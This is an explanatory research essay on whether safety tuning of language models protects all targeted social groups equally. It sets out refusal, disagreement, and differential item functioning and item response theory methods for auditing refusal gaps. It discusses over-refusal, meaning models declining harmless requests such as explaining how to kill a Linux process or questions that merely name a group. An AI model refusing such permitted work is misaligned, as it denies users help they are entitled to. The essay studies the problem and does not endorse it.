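# Testing whether safety tuning of language models generalizes across social groups

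## The question and the two hypotheses

Safety tuning follows pretraining, in which a large language model learns to continue ordinary text. It trains the model to decline harmful requests and to disagree with prejudiced claims. Much of it concerns hatred of social groups, for example in requests for ethnic jokes or for an essay on why members of some religion should not hold public office. No training set can cover every group and every insult, so developers rely on the model to generalize to cases the set does not include. Whether safety tuning generalizes from one social group to another is an empirical question.

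*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) gives an example of two toxic requests to a model that differed only in the group named. The model refused to write stereotypes about Mexicans but listed some common ones about the French. Perhaps the model has a single rule against demeaning people and rates the French request as too mild to trigger it. Or perhaps it has learned to refuse such requests about Mexicans in particular and was never trained to refuse them about the French.

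### How safety tuning works

Developers mostly use three methods, often one after another. In supervised fine-tuning they show the model prompts together with the responses they want, and adjust its parameters so that those responses become more probable. For safety, they mix ordinary prompts and helpful answers with harmful prompts and refusals. The refusals may be a small part of the mix, about five per cent in the example that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training minimizes as

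$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_i \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha) \sum_j \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j)$$

Here each $x_h$ is a harmful request with its refusal $y_r$, and each $x_b$ is a harmless request with its helpful answer $y_a$. The loss $\ell$ is small when the model assigns a high probability to the desired response. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the refusals count.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons between responses rather than from example answers. People see two or more responses to a prompt and say which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that supervised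 fine-tuning trains a model to predict the next word-piece, while RLHF works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons but, as *RISA* (2026) notes, needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Its loss depends on how much tuning has changed the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses from their values under the starting model. The loss falls as the preferred response's probability rises relative to the rejected one's.

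These objectives reward the right response to the prompts in the data, and none has a term for harm itself or for fairness between groups. If those prompts mostly concern a dozen groups, a model can do well in training either by learning a broad concept of harm or by memorizing a dozen sensitive names. Lambert raises the same problem for post-training in general, asking whether a model trained on one task learns a rule that transfers to unseen variants or memorizes surface patterns.

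### Refusal, disagreement and the responses in between

A response can decline a request (refusal) or carry it out (compliance). Many responses do some of both, and researchers classify these differently. Khorramrouz and Levy call a response a partial refusal if it follows the instruction but adds a disclaimer or ethical remarks. One of their examples is an essay that disclaims any wish to spread stereotypes, then argues against giving Canadians important jobs in tech firms. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, would classify such an essay as compliance with warning, which they count as an answer. Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, would count it as a successful attack, since anyone could copy the hateful text.

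*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) uses "partial compliance" in the opposite sense, for a type of refusal in which the model gives general information too vague to act on without openly refusing. The same label can therefore cover both responses that deliver the harmful content and responses that withhold it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sensibly avoids this ambiguity by classifying a response by the content it delivers, regardless of what the model says it will do, since models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer.

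Disagreement is a separate behavior, in which the model engages with a prejudiced claim and rejects it. *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), a dataset of risky questions, puts responses that decline to answer and responses that refute the opinion in the question in different categories, but counts both as harmless. The distinction matters when comparing groups. Suppose a model says "I can't discuss that" when a user calls one nationality lazy, and "No, that's a stereotype" when the user says it of another. A count of refusals would show a large gap between the two nationalities, even though the model didn't endorse the prejudice in either case.

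Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. Lambert gives the example of an early chat model that would not explain how to kill a Linux process because "kill" looked dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) calls this exaggerated safety and tests for it with 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, plus 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Counting refusals of harmful prompts can't detect over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

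### Whose group

"Social group" can mean the people a prompt is about, the person typing it, or the people whose judgments were used in training. Both hypotheses concern the first of these, the target group. In the opening example, the targets are Mexicans and the French, and nothing is known about the user.

A model may also treat users differently, for example by answering a question for someone who presents as a young woman but declining the same question from someone who presents as an old man. Khorramrouz and Levy distinguish their work from earlier studies of user personas, which examine this kind of difference. A model could treat all users equally and still protect some targets better than others.

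Annotators are the people who write, rate or rank responses for training. Their backgrounds matter because, as *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) points out, gender, race, age and education shape what people perceive as safe. Some datasets, such as DICES, record these attributes for each rater. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that pipelines that average these differences away may lose perspectives that bear on safety. Annotators could well be a cause of uneven protection. Raters from one country may recognize every insult aimed at one minority but miss the code words for another, and the tuned model would then miss them too. But a finding that raters disagree about harm does not show how a model treats different targets, which has to be tested by varying the target and comparing the model's responses.

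Target groups also differ in salience, meaning how often public debate and safety data present them as victims of prejudice. English text often mentions Americans, Christians and men, but mostly in other connections. It mentions the Roma much less often, but discrimination is probably a large part of what is written about them. Brito and colleagues ask whether safeguards depend on a group's "discourse salience", but elsewhere they write of minorities that dominate the training data, which is a different explanation. If frequency in text alone produced protection, the French should be well protected. The opening example fits salience better, though a single pair of prompts is weak evidence for either explanation.

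### What each hypothesis predicts

The general-rule hypothesis is that safety tuning taught the model one concept of harm, which it applies to whatever group a prompt is about. The rival hypothesis is that tuning taught group-specific safeguards, which protect particular groups and leave others unprotected. Brito and colleagues describe nearly the same choice, between group-specific safeguards and "a generalized notion of harm". The two hypotheses predict different results in four kinds of test.

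| Test | General rule | Group-specific safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally severe harmful prompts about different groups | Equal refusal | More refusal for the groups that tuning covered |
| Harmless prompts that mention a group | Equal treatment, with few refusals if the rule is accurate | More over-refusal for covered groups, if the name alone can set off a refusal |
| Groups absent from the tuning data | Refusal of harmful prompts rises about as much as for covered groups | Little or no rise |
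| The same model before and after tuning | A similar shift for every group | Gaps between groups open or widen |

The prediction about harmless prompts rests on what Xue and colleagues call refusal triggers, which are harmless cues that training has tied to refusal. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video is harmful only because of the fakery, but training pairs the whole sentence with a refusal, so the model can learn to refuse harmless requests about making videos too. The name of a group could plausibly become a trigger in the same way, because it is often most of what remains of a hateful request once the insult is removed. If hateful requests in the tuning data keep naming the same few groups, those names should cause more over-refusal than others.

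Some XSTest prompts ask about nonsensical discrimination against real groups, such as why Jewish people cannot run at the speed of light. Others apply a real form of discrimination to a nonsensical target, such as why white grapes should not have children. If a model refuses the question about Jewish people but answers the same question about Belgians, it is reacting to the group's name. A model that refuses the question about grapes is reacting to the language of discrimination, since there is no group to protect.

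Over-refusal can also be even across groups. *DART* (2026) describes avoidance heuristics that fire whenever demographic terms appear, whatever the context. A model with such heuristics would refuse harmless questions about Belgians and Jews alike, so its refusals would generalize across groups without the model having learned much about harm. A model that answers harmless prompts about every group may still have group-specific safeguards, because a safeguard might activate only when a hostile request names a group it covers. Uneven over-refusal is therefore stronger evidence for group-specific safeguards than its absence is against them.

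It is hard to know which groups were absent from a model's safety tuning. Khorramrouz and Levy note that developers disclose little about the data behind their guardrails, and this is true of open models as well as closed ones. A cleaner test is for researchers to tune a model themselves, leave one group out, and check how the model responds to prompts about that group. The choice of group still matters. A safeguard learned for Mexicans might extend to Guatemalans simply because the two appear in similar sentences. Transfer from nationalities to people with disabilities would be better evidence of a general rule.

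The test compares the model before and after safety tuning because a pretrained model may already respond to groups unequally. Its training data contains a great deal of condemnation of some prejudices and very little of others. A gap in the tuned model could therefore be left over from pretraining, even if safety tuning shifted the model's responses to every group. Attributing the gap to tuning requires comparing the same model on the same prompts at both stages.

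Both hypotheses may well be partly true of real models. Tuning could produce a modest general reluctance to demean people and strong protections for a few salient groups. Refusal would then rise for held-out groups, but by less than for covered ones, and the result could be cited in support of either hypothesis. A model might also follow a general rule for blunt requests but rely on recognizing familiar group names when the request is disguised. So the useful question is often how much of a model's behaviour one rule can explain, and for which groups and kinds of prompt it fails to explain it.

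### Why a gap in refusal rates is not enough

Suppose a model refuses 90 per cent of hostile prompts about one group and 70 per cent about another. This difference alone is not enough to conclude that the model's safeguards are group-specific.

Prompts that are identical except for the group they name may still differ in severity. An essay on why Canadians deserve no access to schools or hospitals is an odd provocation, but the same essay about a minority that a government is shutting out of schools could serve as propaganda. A general rule that weighs likely harm would treat the two differently, and many people would want it to. Khorramrouz and Levy acknowledge that they did not measure how severity changes with the target group. A gap in how the model treats equally harmful prompts would be evidence against a general rule, but someone has to judge, independently of the model, which prompts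 are equally harmful.

The percentage scale also compresses differences near 0 and near 100. This is easier to see with the odds of refusal, which are the probability of refusing divided by the probability of not refusing. If tuning triples the odds for every prompt, a refusal rate of 50 per cent rises 25 points to 75, a rate of 95 per cent rises to about 98, and a rate of 2 per cent rises to about 6. Tuning has the same effect on the odds in all three cases, but the rise in percentage points is more than six times as large at 50 per cent as at either of the other rates.

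This can look like favouritism. If the refusal rate is 50 per cent for one group and 2 per cent for another, tripling the odds of refusal for both widens the gap from 48 points to 69. The odds ratio, which is the odds for one group divided by the odds for the other, stays at 49. The compression can also hide a difference, because a model that refuses nearly everything or almost nothing will show nearly equal rates for all groups, whatever it has learned about them. Comparing odds also relies on an assumption about how refusal grows as prompts get worse, and that assumption needs checking against the data.

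A fair comparison has to hold constant both the severity of the prompts and the model's overall tendency to refuse. Test designers face a similar problem when two populations score differently on a question. They usually address it with differential item functioning analysis, which compares only test-takers who match on the ability the test measures.

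## How differential item functioning tests work, and how to apply them to target groups

Pupils who are equally good at arithmetic should have equal chances of getting an arithmetic question right, whatever language they speak at home. A sum in figures probably meets this standard, but a word problem about cricket may not, because some good pupils will never have seen a match. A test question, or item, shows differential item functioning (DIF) when test-takers of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group.

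A gap in scores can reflect a real difference between groups, which psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities and attitudes, call impact. If one school teaches arithmetic better than another, its pupils will do better on nearly every question, and the test should show it. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, note that groups can have different average scores when no item shows DIF, and equal averages when some items do. Zumbo, in *Three Generations of DIF Analyses* (2007), describes how researchers replaced the term "item bias" with the more neutral "DIF" as they began to distinguish impact from bias. An item with DIF is not automatically unfair, and someone still has to read it and work out why the groups respond differently.

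Some gaps between groups' scores are partly real and partly an effect of the questions. American surveys measure authoritarianism by asking which qualities matter most in children, such as obedience or independence. Black Americans score higher on this scale than White Americans, although they hold more egalitarian views on policy. Zheng (2026), in *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales*, suggests that wanting children to respect their elders may express a norm between generations rather than a liking for hierarchy. When Zheng adjusted for items that the two groups answered differently at the same level of the trait, the gap shrank but did not disappear. A gap in refusals between two target groups could also be partly real and partly an effect of the prompts.

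### Measurement invariance and item response theory

A test has measurement invariance if it relates to the trait it measures in the same way in every group. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the formal definition that Meredith published in 1993:

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Here $X$ is the response, $\xi$ is the trait, $y$ is some level of it, $g$ is a group, and $F$ is the distribution of responses. Once we know a pupil's ability, learning the pupil's group should not change our prediction of their answers. An individual item shows DIF when it violates this condition.

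Nobody observes ability directly, which is why psychometricians call it a latent trait. Item response theory (IRT) infers it from the answers, using a model of how the trait and the item together produce a response. In the one-parameter logistic model, also known as the Rasch model, the probability of a right answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty on the same scale. When the two are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. When ability is one unit above difficulty, it is 73 per cent. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination $a$ for each item:

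$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

An item with high discrimination $a$ separates strong from weak test-takers sharply. A test-taker whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty has an 88 per cent chance of answering correctly if $a = 2$, but only 62 per cent if $a = 0.5$.

These models apply to safety tests if the test-takers are language models and refusing a harmful request counts as the right answer. Then $\theta$ is a language model's readiness to refuse harmful requests, or its caution for short, and $b$ is how hard the prompt is to refuse. A blunt request for a racist joke would have a low $b$, and the same request inside an innocent-looking story would have a higher one. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the responses of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Discrimination varied about tenfold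 within each benchmark, and the paper's tests rejected the one-parameter model on all eight.

Psychometricians distinguish several levels of invariance:

| Level | What has to be equal across groups | What it would mean for refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configural | The same items reflect the same trait | One kind of caution lies behind refusals about every target |
| Metric | Discriminations as well | A template separates cautious from incautious models equally well, whatever the target |
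| Scalar | Difficulties as well | Equally cautious models are equally likely to refuse, whatever the target |
| Partial | Discriminations and difficulties of some items only | Some templates are comparable across targets and others are not |

Zheng notes that full scalar invariance is often unrealistic in survey research. Partial invariance is enough to compare group averages if the researcher knows which items are invariant. If even configural invariance fails, for example because a model's caution about religion is only weakly related to its caution about disability, a single score for caution has no clear meaning.

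### Testing an item for DIF

The Mantel–Haenszel method needs no model of the trait. The researcher sorts test-takers into bands by their total score, so that each band contains people of roughly equal ability, and then compares the groups only within bands. Each band yields an odds ratio, and a weighted formula pools them. For refusals about groups A and B it is

$$\hat{\alpha}_{MH} = \frac{\sum_k r_{Ak}\, c_{Bk} / n_k}{\sum_k c_{Ak}\, r_{Bk} / n_k}$$

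where $r_{Ak}$ and $c_{Ak}$ are the numbers of refusals and of other responses to prompts about group A in band $k$, $r_{Bk}$ and $c_{Bk}$ are the same for group B, and $n_k$ is the number of responses in the band.

An invented example shows the calculation:

| Band | Refusals, group A | Refusals, group B | Raw gap | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less cautious models | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 20 points | 2.25 |
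| More cautious models | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 10 points | 2.25 |

Among the less cautious models, the odds of refusal are 60/40, or 1.5, for group A and 40/60, or 0.67, for group B. Among the more cautious models, they are 9 and 4. The odds ratio is 2.25 in both cases. In the pooled formula, the numerator is 60 × 60/200 + 90 × 20/200 = 27 and the denominator is 40 × 40/200 + 10 × 80/200 = 12, which also gives 2.25. On the odds scale, the more cautious models favour group A just as much as the less cautious ones do, although the raw gaps alone would suggest that they treat the groups more equally.

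Combining the bands before comparing the groups gives 150 refusals out of 200 prompts about A and 120 out of 200 about B, an odds ratio of 2.0. This ratio understates the effect in each band, even though both sets of prompts went to the same models.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) multiplies the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by −2.35. For a ratio of 2.25, the result has an absolute value of about 1.9. ETS treats values below 1.0 as negligible and values of 1.5 or more as large, but a large effect must also be significantly above 1.0, which this example narrowly misses with only 400 responses. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) examines these rules and the sample sizes they need. The rules were designed for school tests, and their cut-offs may not suit refusals. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) applied them to differences between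 languages in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, and almost every prompt fell into the top category. It seems safer to report the odds ratio together with the refusal rates it implies.

Logistic regression is a more flexible way to make the same comparison:

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = w_0 + w_1 S + w_2 G + w_3 (S \times G)$$

$S$ is the matching score, and $G$ is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. The researcher first fits the equation with $S$ alone, then adds $G$, then adds the product of the two, and checks whether each addition improves the fit. In the invented example, $S$ is 0 for the less cautious models and 1 for the more cautious ones. The odds of refusal are 0.67 for the less cautious models and group B. They are 6 times as high for the more cautious models, and naming group A instead of group B multiplies them by 2.25. The product term is zero because naming group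 A has the same effect in both bands.

This is uniform DIF, in which the odds ratio is constant across the trait. If $w_3$ is not zero, the ratio changes with the trait and the DIF is non-uniform. Suppose the more cautious models had refused 80 of 100 prompts about each group. The odds ratio would be 2.25 among the less cautious models and 1 among the more cautious ones, and Mantel–Haenszel would pool them into about 1.6, which is inaccurate for both bands. In safety tuning, a gap that exists only among less cautious models would be consistent with the idea that stricter tuning eventually covers the neglected groups too.

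Lord's chi-square works with the item response models themselves. The researcher fits the two-parameter model separately in each group and compares the two sets of estimates for an item:

$$\chi^2 = (\hat{v}_A - \hat{v}_B)^{\top} (\Sigma_A + \Sigma_B)^{-1} (\hat{v}_A - \hat{v}_B)$$

Each $\hat{v}$ contains the item's estimated discrimination and difficulty, and each $\Sigma$ contains the sampling variances and covariance of those estimates. The statistic is large when the two groups' estimates differ by more than sampling error would produce, and values above 5.99 are significant at the 5 per cent level. Suppose the discriminations agree and are uncorrelated with the difficulties, which differ by 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2 in each group. The statistic is then 0.25/0.08, or about 3.1, so the researcher can't conclude that the item has DIF. The method detects both uniform and non-uniform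 DIF, but it only works if the two sets of estimates are on the same scale.

### Choosing anchors

Putting two groups on one scale is difficult because the scale has to come from answers that may contain DIF. In the Rasch model, adding 0.8 to the ability of everyone in one group and making every item 0.8 harder for that group leaves every probability unchanged. Researchers therefore can't tell from the answers whether the group is more able and the items are harder for it, or the group is no more able and the items are equally hard for everyone. To settle this, the researcher assumes that one item, called an anchor, works the same way in both groups, and measures the other items against it.

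Wallin and Huang give an example of how a biased anchor distorts the results. Three of five items are fair, and the other two favour one group by 0.6 and 0.8 on the log-odds scale. If the researcher picks the item with the 0.8 advantage as the anchor, the analysis treats that item as fair. It then overestimates the group's ability by 0.8, and the three fair items each appear to disadvantage the group by 0.8. These incorrect estimates fit the answers exactly as well as the correct ones.

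One remedy is to choose anchors from the data. In purification, the researcher tests all the items, drops those that show DIF from the matching score, and repeats until the set stops changing. Each round depends on the anchors from the previous one, so the procedure can end with a bad set. Another approach is to assume that most items are fair and choose the scale that minimizes the sum of the absolute DIF effects. In the Rasch model, this sets the median effect to zero. This gives the correct result in the five-item example, where the median effect is already zero. If three of the five items had favoured the group, it would have made the two fair items look biased.

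Zhang and colleagues tested a similar method by simulation. They ranked 315 prompts by Lord's chi-square and kept as anchors the 40 that seemed to vary least. When half the prompts had DIF, split equally between the two directions, only about 4 per cent of the anchors had it. When all the DIF ran in one direction, 60 per cent of the anchors had it, which is worse than choosing at random.

This is a problem for research on target groups. A group-specific safeguard would presumably raise refusals on most prompts about the group it covers, so the DIF would run mainly in one direction. Researchers should therefore choose anchors without relying on the models' responses. They could have people rate how harmful each version of a prompt is, or they could pick requests whose harm hardly depends on the target. For example, help with poisoning a neighbour is about equally dangerous whether the neighbour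 is French or Mexican.

### Making the target the group

In school testing, the groups consist of test-takers. In tests of target groups, the test-taker is a language model and the group is part of the prompt. The same models answer the prompts about Mexicans and the prompts about the French, which removes the usual worry about impact. The problem is instead that changing the target may change how harmful the request is. A related problem arises in *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 doctoral thesis from the University of Washington that treats prompt formats as groups. A new format can change both the difficulty of a task and the capability of the model.

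An equation that Zhang and colleagues used for languages can separate the possible effects of a target:

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \text{logistic}\big(a_i[(\theta_j + \delta_{jg}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_g + \tau_{ig})]\big)$$

Prompt $i$ is a template such as "write a joke that mocks" some group, $j$ is a language model, and $g$ is the target group. The logistic function turns the quantity in brackets into a probability, as in the two-parameter model. $\theta_j$ is the language model's general caution, and $\beta_i$ is how hard the template is to refuse when it names a reference target. For reference targets, $\gamma$, $\tau$ and $\delta$ are all zero. For any other target, a positive $\gamma$ or $\tau$ makes refusal less likely, and a positive $\delta$ makes it more likely.

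Suppose $a$ and $\theta$ are 1 and $\beta$ is 0, so the model refuses the reference version 73 per cent of the time. A $\gamma$ of 0.5 for the new target lowers this to 62 per cent. A $\tau$ of 0.5 for this template with this target lowers it further to 50 per cent, and a $\delta$ of −0.5 for this model with this target then lowers it to 38 per cent. Any one of these three terms could have produced the total drop of 35 points, and they have different implications for the two hypotheses.

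The target effect $\gamma$ is the same for all models and templates. If it is positive for the French, every model is less likely to refuse a request about them than the same request about the reference target. A general rule can produce this effect if hostile requests about the French really do less harm. Group-specific safeguards can also produce it if every developer's tuning data neglect the French. Telling these explanations apart requires independent severity ratings. A standard search for DIF would miss the effect because it looks for prompts that stand out from the rest, and this effect is the same for every prompt about the group.

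A nonzero $\tau$ means that one template gives unusual results with one target. Any sensible rule would lead to some nonzero values. For example, "They should not be allowed to drive" is bigotry when said about Catholics but a safety requirement when said about blind people. Group-specific safeguards would produce a narrower pattern, in which models refuse a familiar insult about a covered group but comply with an unfamiliar one that raters consider just as bad.

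The most direct evidence for group-specific safeguards would come from $\delta$, the departure of one model on one target. Suppose one model protects Muslims more than its general caution predicts and the Roma less, while another does the opposite. The severity of the prompts can't explain this, because both models answered the same ones. A general rule still could, if each model applied one concept of harm but the two weighed, say, past persecution differently. Small values of $\delta$ would not establish a general rule, because if all developers cover the same few groups, the models will agree with one another and the unevenness will show up in $\gamma$.

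The answers alone don't determine these quantities either. Adding 0.3 to a target's $\gamma$ and subtracting 0.3 from each of its $\tau$ values leaves every prediction unchanged, and so does adding 0.3 to its $\gamma$ and to each of its $\delta$ values. The researcher has to impose constraints, for example that $\tau$ is close to zero for the anchors and that $\delta$ averages zero across models. Zhang and colleagues kept $\tau$ near zero for their anchors and assumed that most of the remaining values were small. The equation also gives each template the same discrimination for every target, which rules out non-uniform DIF in which discrimination varies by target. Allowing that variation would add many more parameters.

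### Paired answers and related models

When a model answers two versions of the same template, the analysis should treat the answers as a pair. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 templates when they name group A and 40 when they name group B. It might refuse both versions of 35 templates, neither version of 35, only the A version of 25 and only the B version of 5. The 70 templates with matching answers contain no information about which group the model favours. The other 30 split 25 to 5, which gives an odds ratio of 5 for a given template. McNemar's test, which uses only these 30 pairs, gives a chi-square of 13.3. A chi-square test that ignores the pairing gives 8.0 for any pattern of answers with the same totals.

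Many studies ignore the pairing between versions of a prompt. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), which varied the user's identity rather than the target, found 706 prompts that models completed for some users and refused for others. It compared the refusal rates with two-proportion z-tests, which treat the answers as independent samples. Khorramrouz and Levy gave each model the same templates with different targets and compared the distributions of responses with a chi-square test, which makes the same assumption. Lord's chi-square also needs a correction. Its formula adds the sampling variances of the two groups' estimates as if they were independent. When the same models answer both versions, the estimates are correlated, so the formula will usually overstate the uncertainty of the difference.

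Ignoring the relations between models makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Models from one developer often share pretraining data, safety data and a written policy on what to refuse. If that policy singles out antisemitism, ten of the developer's models may show the same pattern and should count as closer to one observation than ten. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used Mantel–Haenszel to compare 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic, and they warn that such clustering may have inflated the differences they found. Using models from many developers helps only partly, because different developers may build on the same pretrained model. Sühr and colleagues note that the roughly 4,500 models on a public leaderboard were built on very few pretrained ones. It is also unclear what population a sample of language models represents.

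Some data sets also count the same model several times as separate test-takers. Zhang and colleagues' 61 model configurations were 16 models at up to four sampling settings each. Two settings of one model differed in estimated caution by 0.044 on average, while different models differed by 0.465 even when their overall failure rates were within a percentage point. A standard correction for clustered samples reduces the 61 to about 16 independent test-takers. The researchers also refitted their statistical model with one configuration per language model and got much the same results. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) collected 105 responses to each question from each of six models and counted them as a sample of 630. Repeated answers make the estimate for each model more precise but provide no evidence about how models in general behave.

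Even if the models are independent, there are few of them compared with the thousands of people who often take a human test. With 40 models, each combination of template and target has 40 answers. If about half are refusals, the odds ratio between two targets on one template has to reach roughly 2.4 to be significant in an ordinary test, which could easily miss an effect as large as the one in the invented example. With 100 templates and 16 targets, there are also 1,500 comparisons with the reference target, and about 75 of them would be significant by chance. To limit chance findings, Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 sets of responses without DIF, took the largest statistic from each set, and flagged a real prompt only if its statistic exceeded 95 per cent of those maxima. This guards well against false alarms but makes modest effects even harder to detect.

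The calculations can also fail when samples are small. Mantel–Haenszel gave no result for about a third of the comparisons that Zhang and colleagues tried, because some bands had few or no answers in a cell of the table. In the two-parameter model, a prompt's discrimination has no finite estimate if the prompt happens to divide the models perfectly, since a steeper curve always fits better. To check how much this matters, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating prompts in one half, and estimated their discrimination again in the other. The prompts kept only 28 per cent of their discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38 per cent on HarmBench, a similar benchmark. Prior distributions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised these figures to 68 and 76 per cent.

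Priors of this kind are probably unavoidable with a few dozen models, but they also pull real differences towards zero. Estimating the average effect of a target over many templates is more realistic than looking for DIF in each prompt. Stewart and colleagues point out that a matching score built from the items under test can absorb real differences between groups of models. For example, a caution score based mostly on prompts about Muslims would partly measure the safeguard for Muslims. Harmful requests that mention no social group, such as requests for help with fraud, would be a better basis for matching, provided that models that are more cautious about fraud are also more cautious about hatred.

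### Comparing a model before and after tuning

Several of these problems become smaller when researchers compare a model with itself. Sühr and colleagues count this among the advantages of testing machines, since an experimenter can change one thing about a model and leave the rest alone, which is rarely possible with people. Let $\theta'$ and $\delta'$ be the values after safety tuning. If the properties of the prompts stay the same, the change in the log-odds of refusal is

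$$\log \frac{P'}{1-P'} - \log \frac{P}{1-P} = a_i[(\theta'_j - \theta_j) + (\delta'_{jg} - \delta_{jg})]$$

The terms $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ cancel out, along with any gap between groups that came from pretraining and that tuning does not change. If tuning produces a general rule, $\theta$ should rise and $\delta$ should stay the same. If it produces group-specific safeguards, $\delta$ should rise for the groups in the tuning data relative to the others. The comparison also doesn't need a representative sample of models, because one model is enough to measure how a particular kind of tuning affected it, although other models might respond differently.

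Suppose a model refuses 10 per cent of prompts about group A and 5 per cent about group B before tuning, and 80 per cent about group A afterwards. Tuning has multiplied the odds of refusal for group A by 36. If it affected both groups equally, the same factor would raise refusals about group B to about 65 per cent. If they rose to only 40 per cent, their odds would have increased less than thirteenfold, and tuning would have favoured group A by a factor of about 2.8.

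A model fresh from pretraining is a poor choice for the "before" model because it seldom refuses anything, so its refusal rates are all near zero and are little help in comparing groups. A copy trained to follow instructions on data without refusals is easier to interpret. If that copy still almost never refuses, researchers can compare the probability it assigns to a fixed refusal sentence for each target, though this is a less natural measure than what the model writes.

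Severity may not cancel completely either, because the equation assumes that the model responds to severity in the same way before and after tuning. If severity did not affect the earlier model's refusals, and tuning taught a general rule that takes it into account, refusals would rise more for the groups with more harmful prompts, which would look like a group-specific effect. Severity ratings are also useful here. Tuning a second copy of the model without one group's examples makes the comparison cleaner still. Any difference between the two copies on that group must then come from the missing examples or from chance variation in training.

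As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run this full design on refusals, with matched severity, target groups as the grouping variable and the same model before and after tuning, so the available evidence on target groups comes from studies that each carry out part of it. Khorramrouz and Levy come close, but they compare refusal rates in finished models. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also audits models by refusal rates, and it warns that raw rates can mislead because some groups appear more often in toxic prompts and others in harmless ones. Researchers have applied DIF methods to refusals, but with developers or languages as the groups. *Large language model psychometrics* (2025), a review of the wider field by Ye, Jin and colleagues, notes that DIF and measurement invariance come up mainly where language models are used to test people.

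## Whether refusal is one trait: audits by developer and by language

DIF analysis compares responses at the same level of a trait, so it makes sense only if responses can be matched on a single trait. If models that are cautious about fraud are also cautious about weapons and racist jokes, one score can summarize their caution. If these are separate tendencies, two models with the same total score may differ on many prompts simply because one is stricter about fraud and the other about weapons. Researchers have examined this mostly on general safety benchmarks, where few prompts concern social groups, and they disagree about whether caution is one trait.

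### HarmBench and 81 models

Stewart and colleagues used data from HELM Safety, Stanford University's public leaderboard. Four of its five test sets appeared to measure how readily a model refuses harmful requests. On three, the 81 models passed 92 to 94 per cent of the prompts on average, which left too little variation to analyse. Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67 per cent, still separated the models.

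The analysis covered 398 HarmBench prompts of three types. The 199 standard prompts make a harmful request directly, the 99 contextual prompts embed one in a longer text, and the 100 copyright prompts ask for protected material such as song lyrics. The researchers hid a fifth of the responses, fitted statistical models to the rest, and measured how well each one predicted the hidden responses. Their main measure was the log-loss:

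$$\text{log-loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p_n$$

Here $p_n$ is the probability that the statistical model gave to the actual outcome of hidden response $n$. Lower scores are better, and predicting a 67 per cent chance of passing every time would score about 0.63. The best model with a single dimension of caution scored 0.322, and a model with three dimensions, one for each type of prompt, scored 0.258. The geometric mean probability given to the actual outcome was 72 per cent for the first model and 77 per cent for the second. The three-dimension model scored better in all five random splits of the data.

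Part of this advantage may come from difficulties in fitting the models. The two-parameter model with one dimension did much worse, at 0.470, and its published fit statistics imply that it fit even the training responses worse than the Rasch model did. That should be impossible, because the Rasch model is the special case in which all discriminations are equal. The software apparently failed to find the best two-parameter solution. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 conditions and found that the estimation methods that can handle large benchmarks may be unreliable when there are few language models or their abilities are not normally distributed. Still, the advantage of three dimensions is probably real, because it also appears among the Rasch models, which are simpler to fit, where one dimension gives 0.330 and three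 give 0.263.

Much of it seems to come from copyright. Caution on standard prompts correlated at 0.785 with caution on contextual prompts, but at only 0.451 with caution on copyright prompts. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a song depends mostly on what it memorized in training. A model that never learned the lyrics will pass the prompt without being cautious. When they removed the copyright prompts and fitted new models, the one-dimensional model had a log-loss of 0.293 and the two-dimensional model had 0.278. The second dimension again helped in every split, but raised the typical probability by only about one percentage point.

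### How the matching score changes the DIF results

The same researchers then looked for DIF between the OpenAI and Anthropic models. When they matched models on a single HarmBench score, 13 prompts exceeded the strict cut-off they had set by simulation. Only one did when they matched separately within standard, contextual and copyright prompts. Two prompts, both about cybercrime, exceeded it when they matched within HarmBench's seven subject areas.

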